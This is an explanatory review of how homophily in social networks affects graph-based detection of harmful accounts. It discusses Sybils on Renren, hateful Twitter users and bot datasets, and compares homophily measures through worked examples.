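# Homophily in social networks and the detection of isolated harmful accounts

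## Homophily and the classification of accounts

Homophily is the tendency of connected people to resemble one another. Friends often share an age group, a religion, a level of education or a set of opinions. Social media platforms, and the researchers who study them, use this tendency to look for harmful accounts: accounts that break a platform's rules in a way that hurts others, such as those of hateful users, harassers, scammers and malicious fakes. If harmful accounts connect mainly to one another, then an account's contacts are evidence about the account itself. The evidence misleads when a harmful account has mostly or only benign contacts. Such an account is an isolated harmful account. (The isolation is from other harmful accounts; it may have hundreds of ordinary friends.)

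Sybil accounts are fake accounts that one operator runs in large numbers. Between 2008 and February 2011, Renren, a Chinese social network similar to Facebook, banned about 660,000 of them, which were often used to spread advertising. A typical one had a complete, realistic profile and only genuine users as friends. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) found that more than 70% of the banned accounts had no tie to any other Sybil account. Existing detectors, such as SybilGuard, searched for a tight cluster of fakes with few ties to the rest of the network, so they would classify an account with only genuine friends as genuine. The researchers concluded that such detectors were unlikely to succeed on real platforms.

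Yang and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of ties. A decade later, in *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2021) observed a similar error in a trained detector. They compared two ways of detecting hateful users on Twitter and on Gab, a loosely moderated platform. One classifier used only the text of a user's posts, while the other was a graph neural network (GNN), which combines each account's features with those of its neighbours. The GNN did better overall. They then sampled up to 20 users from each kind of disagreement between the classifiers, and used an explanation tool to identify the ten accounts that had most influenced the GNN's answer for each user. Where the GNN was right and the text classifier wrong, an average of seven of the ten accounts were hateful. Where the text classifier was right and the GNN wrong, an average of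 six were not hateful. The samples are small, and a neighbourhood where six in ten accounts are not hateful is far from wholly benign, so the result is more useful as a hint about the mechanism than as a measure of its size.

### Accounts, ties, labels and features

Researchers represent a social network as a graph, in which each account is a point, called a node, and each tie between two accounts is a line, called an edge. An account's neighbours are the accounts it shares a tie with. Each account also has a label, here harmful or benign, and a list of features. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) sorts features by origin: the profile (username, account age), the content (posts, images), the graph (such as number of followers) and private data (such as IP addresses). A detector receives the graph, the labels of a few accounts and usually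 some features, and has to predict the labels of the remaining accounts.

Few accounts have labels. For Gab, two doctoral students read the posts of 900 users and discarded the cases on which they could not agree, which left 798 labels in a network of about 47,000 accounts, or under 2%. Describing an account's neighbours as benign therefore often means only that nobody has found them to be harmful. Labelling methods that take less work can mislabel accounts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan give the example of a study that counted accounts as fake if they had disappeared after a certain period and as real if they were still active, although a sophisticated fake can stay active for a long time.

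Ties need as much care as labels, because they can represent very different acts. On Twitter or Gab, one user can follow another without asking, so a follow is a one-way tie that shows only the follower's interest. A Renren friendship is mutual, since one user sends a request and the other accepts it. A retweet passes on another user's post, which indicates attention and often agreement. A message shows that one account contacted another, whether or not the contact was welcome. Because harassers message their victims, a graph of messages may place a harasser among benign accounts, even if the same person often follows and retweets other harassers.

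*Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) reviews detectors built on follows, on retweets, and on how intensively users of a French gaming site talked to each other. The choice sometimes depends on the available data. Das and colleagues used follows on Gab but retweets on Twitter because their Twitter data contained no follows. Whether an account counts as isolated depends on the kind of tie, so a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

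### Where homophily comes from

Sociologists of the 1920s and 1930s noticed that schoolchildren made friends with children like themselves, and Lazarsfeld and Merton established the word "homophily" in a 1954 study of friendship. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review, defines homophily as contact between similar people occurring at a higher rate than contact between dissimilar people. The review reports it in marriage, friendship, work and even in who appears together in public, and finds that it is stronger where two people share several kinds of tie. In one national survey of adults in the United States, only 8% of those who named at least two people with whom they discussed important matters named anyone of another race. Random choice would have produced more than seven times as much mixing.

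Measuring homophily requires a comparison with random choice. McPherson and colleagues distinguish baseline homophily, the similarity that results from group sizes alone, from inbreeding homophily, the similarity beyond that level. If 99 of every 100 accounts on a platform are benign and ties form at random, both benign and harmful accounts will have almost entirely benign neighbours.

Similarity above the baseline has several possible causes. *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (Altenburger and Ugander, 2017) separates choice homophily, where people prefer similar others, from induced homophily, where people mostly meet similar others, for example because they attend the same school. Influence can also make friends who started out different become alike. Ties between dissimilar people also end sooner, so the ties that remain are more often between similar people. Researchers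 cannot distinguish these processes using a single snapshot of a network. McPherson and colleagues describe how researchers once took adolescents' resemblance to their friends as evidence of peer influence, before studies that followed people over time began to separate influence from selection.

A detector can use the correlation whatever its cause, but knowing the causes helps predict where it will fail. A hateful user who wants agreement has a reason to seek out other hateful users, while a scammer needs victims and so has a reason to seek out people who are not scammers. Influence takes time, so a user only recently won over by a hateful community may still have the contacts they made before. It is doubtful that the sociology applies to Sybil accounts at all, since their ties are shaped by an operator's aims rather than personal taste. Yang and colleagues concluded from the order in which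 ties appeared on Renren that most of the few ties between Sybil accounts there had arisen by accident.

Some traits show little homophily. Altenburger and Ugander examined friendships at 97 American colleges and found only a slight tendency to befriend people of one's own gender, so methods that guessed a student's gender from the gender of friends did poorly. They warn that homophily can be statistically significant and still be of little use for prediction, which applies equally to harmful accounts.

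### Two inferences from an account's contacts

Detectors use homophily to classify an account as probably harmful if its contacts are harmful, and as benign if its contacts are benign.

The first has real support for hateful users. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018) describes a sample of about 100,000 accounts linked by retweets, in which hateful users were densely connected. A method that used the graph detected them better than methods that used content alone. However, Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale explain in *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) that accounts were selected for labelling based partly on their neighbours' posts, in order to include users with hateful neighbours. This is a sensible way to find coded hate speech, but it may underrepresent isolated hateful users. Ahmed et al. and Das et al. both reused this sample, so the three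 studies are less independent than they appear.

The case for the second inference rests on what an account can control. As Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan point out, a fake account can write whatever it likes in its own profile, but other users decide whether to accept its friend requests. If genuine users mostly refuse requests from fake accounts, acceptance by many of them is evidence that an account is genuine. Language models have made this argument more attractive because they make fluent, human-sounding text easy to produce. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, replaced the text of selected bots (automated accounts, not all of them harmful) with matched human text. Their detector's text component then performed much worse, while its graph component stayed stable.

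An accepted friend request may be only weak evidence that the sender is genuine. In a sample of 1,000 Sybil (fake) accounts on Renren, users accepted 26% of the requests these accounts sent, compared with 79% of requests from normal users. People seem to have been fairly good at refusing fakes, but a fake account that sends enough requests can still acquire a circle of friends made up entirely of genuine users. A follow is even weaker evidence, because it does not require acceptance.

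The two inferences also differ in how often they are right. In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them harmful. Forty of the harmful accounts have mostly harmful neighbours and 60 have mostly benign ones. Of the 9,900 benign accounts, ten have mostly harmful neighbours. A simple rule flags every account with mostly harmful neighbours and clears the rest. It flags 50 accounts, of which 40 are harmful, so the first inference is right 80% of the time. It clears 9,950, of which 60 are harmful, so the second is right 99.4% of the time.

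The second inference looks safer by those percentages because 99% of the accounts were benign to begin with. Having benign neighbours lowered the probability that an account was harmful only from 1% to about 0.6%. This is very weak evidence, yet the rule used it to clear 60 of the 100 accounts it was supposed to find. The strength of the evidence depends on how many harmful accounts are isolated. If only one of the 100 had been isolated, the same observation would have lowered the probability to about 0.01%, and the second inference would have been sound.

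Homophily varies a great deal between real networks. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* that ties between accounts with the same label make up 92% of all ties in one dataset of bots and humans and 53% in another. A figure for the whole network can also hide a difference between the classes. *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds that, in the graphs researchers use to test anomaly detectors, abnormal nodes have much lower average homophily than normal ones. Part of this gap would arise simply because abnormal nodes are rare, but a detector that relies on neighbours must handle it whatever its cause.

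Classifying accounts by their neighbours can mislabel benign users. Ahmed and colleagues found that more than half of the benign Twitter users their best model misclassified as hateful had hateful neighbours, compared with 3% of the benign users it classified correctly. They call this guilt by association. Mishra and colleagues describe an earlier detector that made faulty generalizations because it profiled users by network homophily alone.

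The same error analysis suggests that benign neighbours do not explain every miss. About 80% of the hateful users the model caught had a benign neighbour, compared with only 51% of those it missed. If benign neighbours were the main reason for misses, one would expect the reverse. However, the comparison counts users with any benign neighbour, not those with mostly benign ones, and the missed users may have had few neighbours of any sort. Ahmed and colleagues also judged 40% of the missed users they read to be labelling errors.

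### Measuring success when harm is rare

The invented platform also illustrates the usual measures. A false positive is a benign account that the detector flags as harmful, and there were ten. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are harmful, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of harmful accounts that the detector flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 53% and stays low if either is low. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random harmful account above a random benign one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

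The rule's accuracy, the share of all accounts it labels correctly, is 99.3%, compared with 99% for a detector that flags no accounts.

This happens with real detectors too. In the Twitter data, 10.9% of the labelled users were hateful, so calling every user normal would have been 89.1% accurate. The best model of Ahmed and colleagues was less accurate, at 87.4%, but it found 76.8% of the hateful users. Its AUC was 90.8%, yet its precision was only 46.1%, so more than half of the users it flagged were not hateful. AUC can be high when precision is this low because it measures how often a model scores a harmful account above a benign one, which does not depend on how many benign accounts there are. The same caution applies to the earlier study of that Twitter sample, which reported an AUC of 95% with the graph and 88% from content.

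The rarity of bots affects training as well as scoring. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RABot* that it biases graph models towards the majority class, so the models systematically mistake bots for humans.

Recall is the closest measure of how well a detector finds isolated harmful accounts, but it averages over all harmful accounts. The 40% recall on the invented platform combines 100% among the accounts with mostly harmful neighbours and zero among the rest. A better detector of clusters could not raise it above 40%. On a platform where most of the known harmful accounts cluster, such a detector would have high overall recall even if it missed every isolated one. To show whether a detector finds isolated accounts, a test has to report recall separately for harmful accounts with benign neighbours. Even then, the test covers only accounts already identified as harmful. An undiscovered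 harmful account is labelled "benign", so classifying it as benign counts as a correct result.

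## Measuring homophily when harmful accounts are rare

Before testing a detector on harmful accounts with benign neighbours, researchers have to find out how many such accounts there are. The most common measure of homophily does not help much with this, because it mostly reflects ties between benign accounts.

### The measures

Edge homophily is the share of ties that join two accounts with the same label:

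edge homophily = same-label ties / all ties

Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan define homophily by this plain ratio. Local homophily is the equivalent for a single account:

local homophily = neighbours with the account's own label / all its neighbours

The share of an account's neighbours that have the same label as the account is undefined if the account has no neighbours. The average of this share over all other accounts, often called node homophily, gives each of them equal weight, whereas edge homophily gives more weight to accounts with many ties.

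Both figures depend heavily on class sizes, where a class is all the accounts with one label. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the example of 100 nodes where a coin flip decides whether any two connect. The expected edge homophily is 0.5 with two classes of 50, but 0.96 with classes of 98 and 2, although labels have no effect on the ties in either case.

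Two other measures subtract the level that chance would produce. Class homophily does this for each class k and adds up the results:

class homophily = 1/(C − 1) × Σ max(0, w(k) − n(k)/n)

C is the number of classes, w(k) is the share of class k's ties that lead back to class k, and n(k)/n is the class's share of all accounts. Adjusted homophily corrects edge homophily instead:

adjusted homophily = (edge homophily − Σ q(k)²) / (1 − Σ q(k)²)

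q(k) is the share of all tie ends that belong to accounts in class k. If the ends were paired at random, a tie would join two accounts of class k with a probability of about q(k)². The sum of q(k)² over all classes is therefore the edge homophily expected by chance. Subtracting this sum gives random mixing a score of 0, and the division gives a network with only same-label ties a score of 1. This measure is called the assortativity coefficient and comes from Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* (2003).

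The choice between n(k)/n and q(k) matters if harmful accounts are unusually active. Suppose spammers are 1% of accounts but hold 10% of tie ends. If ties are independent of labels, 10% of the spammers' neighbours will be spammers. Class homophily compares this with 1%, so its value is 0.09 when it should be 0. The difference for the benign class is −0.09, but the formula replaces negative differences with zero, so this does not cancel the spammers' 0.09. Adjusted homophily compares the spammers' 10% with 10%, so its value is 0.

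Label informativeness measures how much a neighbour's label helps in guessing an account's own:

label informativeness = (H(y) − H(y | y′)) / H(y)

Here y and y′ are the labels at the two ends of a randomly chosen tie. H(y) is the entropy −Σ q(k) log q(k), which measures the uncertainty about y, and H(y | y′) is the uncertainty that remains once y′ is known. The result is 0 if y′ gives no information about y and 1 if y′ determines y.

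Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, introduced label informativeness, and also proposed five properties that a good homophily measure should have:

- Maximal agreement: every network with only same-label ties gets the same top value.
- Minimal agreement: every network with only different-label ties gets the same bottom value.
- Constant baseline: the value is the same whenever ties ignore labels, whatever the class sizes.
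- Empty class tolerance: adding a label that no account has changes nothing.
- Monotonicity: a new same-label tie raises the value, and a new different-label tie lowers it.

| Measure | Maximal agreement | Minimal agreement | Constant baseline | Empty class tolerance | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge homophily | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Average local homophily | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
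| Class homophily | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Adjusted homophily | yes | no | yes | yes | only above a threshold, which is always below 0.5 |

A constant baseline matters most when harm is rare, and adjusted homophily is the only one of these four measures that has one. Platonov and colleagues therefore recommended it. They proved that label informativeness also has a constant baseline. The proofs for both measures apply to very large networks and assume that the smaller class's share of the ties is not too small, so the baseline is only approximate for a very rare kind of harm on a small platform.

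### A network with 100 harmful accounts

Suppose a network has 10,000 accounts with 20 ties each, and 100 of the accounts are harmful. Its 100,000 ties have 200,000 ends, of which harmful accounts hold 2,000. The share of tie ends held by each class, q, is therefore 0.01 for the harmful class and 0.99 for the benign class. The edge homophily expected by chance is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802.

In the scattered version, harmful accounts have ties only to benign ones. There are 2,000 of these mixed ties and 98,000 ties between benign accounts, so edge homophily is 0.98. Adjusted homophily is (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01.

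In the clustered version, each harmful account has ten harmful neighbours and ten benign ones. There are 500 ties between harmful accounts (100 × 10 / 2, because 100 × 10 counts each tie twice), 1,000 mixed ties and 98,500 ties between benign accounts. Edge homophily is 0.99, and adjusted homophily is (0.99 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or about 0.49.

A network can thus look almost perfectly homophilous, with an edge homophily of 0.98, even though no harmful account in it has a harmful neighbour. Giving every harmful account ten harmful neighbours raises edge homophily by only 0.01. Adjusted homophily clearly distinguishes the two versions. The correction can be just as large in real data. Platonov and colleagues report a question-answering dataset with an edge homophily of 0.84 and an adjusted homophily of 0.02.

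### Interpreting a value near zero

The scattered version has no ties between harmful accounts, although about ten would be expected by chance. Its adjusted homophily of −0.01 is the lowest value possible in this network because all 2,000 harmful tie ends already lead to benign accounts. *Network Constraints on the Mixing Patterns of Binary Node Metadata* (2019) shows more generally that, with two labels, a network's structure can severely limit the values this measure can reach. A reader who assumes that the scale always runs from −1 to 1 will therefore mistake the greatest possible separation of harmful accounts from one another for random mixing.

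This is the failure of minimal agreement from the table. Mironov and Prokhorenkova designed a measure, unbiased homophily, to repair it, and recommend it over adjusted homophily. For two labels, the version they advise using in practice is:

unbiased homophily = (√(ab) − c) / (√(ab) + c)

where a is the share of ties between harmful accounts, b the share between benign accounts and c half the share of mixed ties. It is 0 for random mixing, as before, but it is 0.87 for the clustered version and −1 for the scattered one.

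Unbiased homophily is probably a clear improvement for many comparisons, but its simple formula loses minimal agreement and monotonicity when only one class has ties within itself. Mironov and Prokhorenkova expect this case to be rare in real datasets, but a network of isolated harmful accounts has exactly this structure. The value is also very sensitive to single ties in such a network. If the scattered network is rewired so that one tie joins two harmful accounts, unbiased homophily jumps from −1 to −0.52, even though the other 98 harmful accounts still have no harmful neighbour. One labelling error could have a similar effect. For one-way ties, such as follows, Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that no measure can have all the properties they require.

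Karimi and Oliveira (2022) raise a different objection in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*. A constant baseline makes only the zero point comparable between networks. In their model, if two accounts in the same group are four times as likely to connect as two from different groups, adjusted homophily is 0.6 when the groups are equal in size. It falls towards 0 as the minority shrinks, even though the preference stays the same. For a minority of 1%, their formula gives about 0.04.

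Karimi and Oliveira treat this as a bias and correct for group size. (Mironov and Prokhorenkova later proved that the corrected measure has no constant baseline.) Whether it is a bias depends on the question. Someone studying whether hateful users prefer one another's company should measure that preference separately from group size. But a detector can use only the neighbours an account has, and in this example about 4% of a harmful account's neighbours are harmful, so the low value seems right for detection.

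### Equal homophily, different information

Neighbours can be informative even when homophily is low. Platonov and colleagues show this with a model of four equally large classes. Suppose the classes are job scammers, job seekers, ticket scammers and football fans. In one network, a quarter of each account's ties go to each class. In another, a quarter go to the account's own class and the other three quarters connect scammers with their targets (job scammers with job seekers, and ticket scammers with football fans).

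Edge homophily is 0.25 in both networks and adjusted homophily is 0. Label informativeness is 0 in the first network but 0.59 in the second, where a job seeker's neighbour is a job scammer three times out of four. When Platonov and colleagues trained GNNs on synthetic networks of this kind, accuracy correlated far more strongly with label informativeness than with homophily. For one GNN, the rank correlations were 0.93 and 0.05, respectively.

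It is less clear how much label informativeness helps with harmful accounts. If the only labels are "harmful" and "benign", and the share of tie ends held by each class is fixed, then adjusted homophily fully determines label informativeness. In the 10,000-account network, label informativeness is about 0.002 in the scattered version and 0.32 in the clustered one, the same ranking as before. The extra information comes from finer labels. Merging the four classes into two would reduce label informativeness in the second network from 0.59 to 0.19. Neighbors' labels may also be less informative in real networks than in the model, since Platonov and colleagues found that most existing heterophilous datasets had a label informativeness of about 0.

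Manir and Oates (2026) add in *ASEHybrid* that ties can improve a prediction only if they carry information about the labels that is missing from the accounts' own features. Knowing that an account has a harmful neighbour does not help if the account's posts already show that it is harmful. This is one reason recent work treats homophily measures more cautiously. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) reports adjusted homophily only to describe its networks, and states that it does not measure how informative or reliable neighbours are. *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* (2026) reports five measures because they can give conflicting results.

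### The distribution within the harmful class

Edge homophily, adjusted homophily, unbiased homophily and label informativeness depend only on how many ties there are within and between the classes, not on how those ties are spread over individual accounts. Reporting several of these measures together does not make up for this omission.

In a third, split version of the network, 50 harmful accounts connect only to one another, and the other 50 connect only to benign accounts. There are 500 ties between harmful accounts (50 × 20 / 2) and 1,000 mixed ties, the same numbers as in the clustered version.

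| | Scattered | Clustered | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge homophily | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average local homophily | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Class homophily | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Adjusted homophily | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Unbiased homophily | −1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Label informativeness | 0.002 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average local homophily of harmful accounts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful accounts with no harmful neighbour | 100 | 0 | 50 |

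Every average is the same for the clustered and split versions, but half of the harmful accounts in the split version are isolated. A reader who saw only an adjusted homophily of 0.49 could not tell that these isolated accounts exist.

Averaging local homophily over the harmful accounts alone is an improvement, because the benign majority no longer dominates the result. *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* does this (confusingly, also under the name "class homophily"). In a financial network of 3.7 million nodes linked by loan guarantees, edge homophily is 0.993, but the average for the abnormal nodes is 0.013. That is roughly what random ties would produce, since 1.3% of the nodes are abnormal. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) lists several other measures that give each group its own value, such as Coleman's 1958 index. These can show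 that a minority mixes differently from the majority, but they are still averages over the minority, so they also fail on the split version.

The remedy is to report the whole distribution of local homophily within the harmful class. In the scattered version all 100 harmful accounts are at 0, in the clustered version all are at 0.5, and in the split version 50 are at 0 and 50 at 1. Peel, Delvenne and Lambiotte (2017), in *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks*, made the general case for looking at individual nodes. They built five networks with an adjusted homophily of exactly 0 but very different local patterns. In early Facebook data, they also found four universities where adjusted homophily by dormitory was about 0.13 but the local distributions had different shapes. Much of the clustering came from first-year students.

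*What Is Missing In Homophily?* (Zheng, Luan and Chen, 2024) summarises the spread in a single number called structural homophily. It is 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation of the neighbour mix within a class to the largest value that deviation can take. For the harmful class, it is 1 in both the scattered and clustered versions, because all harmful accounts within each version have the same mix, and 0 in the split version. It should be reported with the class average, because it is the same for the scattered and clustered versions.

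The harmful class needs its own homophily distribution. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, sort all the nodes of a network into four bins by local homophily and merge any bin with under 1% of the nodes into the next. That is sensible for a general study of GNNs, but the 50 isolated accounts in the split version are only 0.5% of the network, so their bin would be merged into the next.

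Local homophily is also noisy for accounts with few ties. An account with one neighbour can score only 0 or 1. To reduce this noise, Peel and colleagues include more distant accounts at a lower weight, but this makes it harder to tell an isolated account from one whose neighbours have harmful neighbours. For counting isolated accounts, it seems better to keep the plain ratio and report the number of ties beside it.

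Missing labels are harder to deal with. Suppose moderators have found only a random half of the harmful accounts in the clustered version and count every other account as benign. A known harmful account still has ten harmful neighbours, but on average only five of them are labelled, so its local homophily appears to be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Undiscovered harmful accounts therefore make the known ones look more isolated than they are. *A Label-Free Heterophily-Guided Approach for Unsupervised Graph Fraud Detection* (2025) avoids labels by estimating heterophily from how much an account's attributes differ from its neighbours'. But fraudsters often copy the attributes of benign users, as the paper acknowledges, and a close enough copy would make a fraudster with benign neighbours look benign.

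## Which harmful accounts connect to one another

Whether harmful accounts have harmful neighbours depends on the kind of harm and the kind of tie. The best evidence that they do comes from hateful users on Twitter, and the best evidence against it comes from Sybil accounts on Renren. Published figures for bots, which many detection studies use as a stand-in for harmful accounts, seem to contradict each other, but much of the disagreement disappears after correcting for chance.

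### Hateful users who retweet one another

The retweet sample behind much of the research on hateful users comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, a 2018 study by Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues. In October 2017 they followed retweets from account to account and collected 100,386 users, about 2.3 million retweet ties and up to 200 recent tweets per user. Crowd workers read 4,972 of the profiles and judged whether each account endorsed content that humiliated or insulted a group, or supported the narratives of hate groups. They labelled 544 users as hateful and the others as normal.

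Hateful users directed 41.5% of their retweets to other hateful users and 13.1% to normal users. Normal users directed 2.9% of theirs to hateful users and 15.9% to other normal users. The remaining retweets went to unlabelled users, so the share of hateful users' retweets that went to hateful accounts could be anywhere from 41.5% to 86.9%, depending on how many of the unlabelled users were hateful.

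Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that hateful users were 71 times more likely to retweet another hateful user than their share of the sample would suggest. That share is 0.54% (544 of 100,386 users), which should give a ratio of about 77. This discrepancy matters much less than the choice of denominator, because about 95% of the sample had no label and the calculation treats all of these users as not hateful.

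An alternative is to leave out the unlabelled users. Of the hateful users' retweets of labelled accounts, 76% were of hateful ones. Only 11% of the labelled accounts were hateful, so the ratio is about 7. This is probably too low, because the researchers deliberately looked for hateful users to label. The earlier figure of 71 is probably too high. For normal users, 15% of retweets of labelled accounts were of hateful ones, so comparing hateful users with normal ones gives a ratio of 5. All of these ratios show clustering, but the highest is more than ten times the lowest.

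The choice of users for labelling is a more serious problem. A random sample would have included very few hateful users, so Ribeiro and colleagues started from everyone who had used one of 23 terms typical of hate speech, such as "white genocide". They gave these users a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. They then averaged each user's score with the scores of everyone that user had retweeted, and repeated this step once. Finally, they sorted the users into four groups by score (below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, and so on) and drew up to 1,500 from each.

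This procedure finds hateful users who avoid the listed terms but retweet people who use them. It is much worse at finding isolated hateful users. If a user used one of the terms and retweeted 20 people who have no connection to it, the first round of averaging lowers the user's score from 1 to 1/21, and the second lowers it to 1/441, or about 0.002. This score puts the user in the lowest group, presumably with the great majority of the sample.

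Suppose the lowest group contained 90,000 users and 1% of them, or 900, were hateful. Labelling 1,500 users from this group would find about 15 of the 900, while the groups with higher scores would contribute several hundred hateful users to the data. Not all of the 900 would be isolated, but the 41.5% figure would provide very little information about them. The same caution applies to the finding that the median hateful user was more central in the retweet network than the median normal user. Ribeiro and colleagues present this as evidence against the "lone wolf" stereotype, but a lone hateful user had little chance of being included in the labelled set.

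Suspended accounts provide a partial check on the selective labelling, since Twitter, not the researchers, chose them. By mid-January 2018, Twitter had suspended 668 users in the sample, or 0.67%. These users sent 7.5% of their retweets to one another, about 11 times the level expected by chance, so there is clustering even without that labelling. However, Twitter also suspends accounts for spam, and only 96 of the 668 were among the users labelled as hateful.

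The other 92.5% of the suspended users' retweets went to active accounts. Suspended users can thus be 11 times as likely as chance to retweet one another and still have neighbours who are almost all active accounts.

The clustering probably explains why the AUC on hateful users rose from 88% with content alone to 95% with the graph, and F1 from 52% to 67%. Adding just each user's own activity and network position to the content made no difference. This suggests that who the neighbours were mattered more than how many there were, though the two models differ in other ways too. On suspended accounts, the AUC rose from just under 89% to 93%. The hateful users in the test came from the same selective labelling, so the gain on hateful users mainly applies to those who are close to other hateful users.

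### Sybil accounts among genuine friends

Yang and colleagues report that most of Renren's 667,723 banned Sybil accounts had no tie to another Sybil. They give the share as "over 70%" in one place and 80% in another. They also state that the largest connected group, of about 65,000 accounts, held 69% of all Sybils with a tie to another Sybil, which would mean that about 86% of the banned accounts had no such tie.

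The minority with Sybil friends were not much more clustered. They formed 7,094 separate groups, 98% of which had fewer than ten members. In Yang and colleagues' table, the largest group has 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 ties among themselves and 9,848,881 ties to genuine users. On average, each account had about four Sybil friends and 155 genuine friends, so fewer than 3% of its friends were Sybils. In the second largest group, which had 631 accounts, about 0.2% were. Detectors such as SybilGuard look for groups with more ties inside than outside, and none of these groups met that condition.

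Sybils were about 0.6% of Renren's 120 million accounts, so a share of nearly 3% is above the chance level. But this group includes only Sybils that have a Sybil friend, and most Sybils have none. The timing of the ties also suggests that operators did not plan them. Yang and colleagues sorted the friendships of 1,000 random members of the group by when they were created. An operator who wanted to make fakes look established would connect them to each other first and approach genuine users later. Only a handful of accounts showed signs of deliberate linking. In the others, ties to Sybils appeared at random points in the account's life.

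The likely explanation is that operators preferred to approach popular users. Some Sybils had become popular, and Sybils accepted almost every request they received, so operators occasionally befriended other Sybils without knowing it.

These data also have a selection problem, but it works in the opposite direction from the one on Twitter. About 100,000 of the Sybils came from a detector that looked partly for accounts whose friends did not know one another, which may favour scattered Sybils. Renren had found the other 560,000 with older techniques, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. Undiscovered Sybils also count as genuine users. But for the largest group to have as many ties to Sybils as to genuine users, about half of its nearly ten million ties to supposedly genuine users would have to lead to undiscovered Sybils, which is hard to believe.

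A more important limit is that the data end in 2011. They show that a very large population of harmful accounts can be almost entirely isolated, but not how common this is today.

### Bots in the Twitter datasets

Not all bots are harmful, so their ties are only indirect evidence about harmful accounts. Bots are still relevant because public bot-detection datasets include labels and ties, and researchers test many graph-based detectors on them.

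In two of these datasets, He and colleagues report edge homophily of 0.53 (TwiBot-20) and 0.92 (MGTAB). TwiBot-20 has 11,826 labelled accounts, 56% of them bots. *MGTAB* (2023) describes 10,199 expert-labelled accounts, 27% of them bots, with seven kinds of tie between accounts. A rough estimate from these class shares puts the edge homophily expected by chance at 0.51 for TwiBot-20 and 0.61 for MGTAB. Adjusted homophily would then be about 0.05 and 0.8, which would mean that bots mix almost at random in TwiBot-20 but cluster strongly in MGTAB.

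The value of 0.8 is almost certainly wrong, because adjusted homophily depends on each class's share of tie ends and not on its share of accounts. Ye, He and colleagues (2023), in *HOFA*, calculated class homophily for both datasets and obtained 0.11 for TwiBot-20 and 0.21 for MGTAB. With two labels, class homophily is never lower than adjusted homophily, so the adjusted value for MGTAB can be at most about 0.21. (The two teams may have built the network slightly differently, so the numbers need not fit together exactly.)

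An edge homophily of 0.92 is compatible with such a low adjusted homophily if bots have few ties. Bots make up 27% of the accounts in MGTAB, but if they hold only about 5% of the tie ends, random pairing alone would produce an edge homophily of about 0.9. With that share of tie ends, roughly a quarter of a bot's neighbours would be bots, compared with 4% of a human's. With two labels, adjusted homophily is the difference between these two shares. So bots in MGTAB have a moderate tendency to connect to one another, but most of their neighbours are human.

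MGTAB's average local homophily supports this reading. *BSG4Bot* (Miao, Liu and Gao, 2024) reports it as 0.65, far below the edge homophily of 0.92. Accounts with many ties contribute most to edge homophily, and in MGTAB these seem to be mostly humans connected to other humans. A typical account's neighbours are much more mixed.

The figures for TwiBot-20 have a weaker basis. According to *Muti-scale Graph Neural Network with Signed-attention for Social Bot Detection* (2023), TwiBot-20 has only 15,434 ties between labelled accounts, an average of fewer than three neighbours per account. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan explain that researchers often select accounts for labelling in a way that leaves them far apart in the network. A bot may have had hundreds of bot followers even if the dataset contains only one or none of them.

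### Who follows and who is followed

A bot can follow one kind of account and attract another. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BotSCL*, measured the two directions separately, for TwiBot-20 and for TwiBot-22, a later dataset with labels for all of its one million accounts. They report how often each class connects to its own class. Their figures also give the share of bots among the neighbours of humans, which is the comparison that matters:

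| | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Bots among all labelled accounts | 55.7% | 14.0% |
| Bots among the accounts that bots follow | 75.3% | 6.3% |
| Bots among the accounts that humans follow | 66.4% | 3.8% |
| Bots among the followers of bots | 29.0% | 16.6% |
| Bots among the followers of humans | 18.6% | 12.0% |

Bots in TwiBot-20 have only a weak tendency to connect to other bots. The share of bots among the accounts they follow is about ten percentage points higher than it is for humans, and the same is true of their followers. Both groups mostly follow bots, because the accounts labelled as bots in this dataset are followed more often by everyone, and both have mostly human followers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bots are homophilous in whom they follow and heterophilous in who follows them, but the humans follow and are followed in nearly the same pattern.

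In TwiBot-22, about 94% of the accounts that bots follow are human, and the share is even higher among the accounts that humans follow. Bots have almost entirely human neighbours because nearly all accounts in the dataset do. Wu and colleagues attribute the bots' figure partly to the small number of bots, but they also see it as a sign that bots actively seek out humans. The comparison with humans does not support that second explanation.

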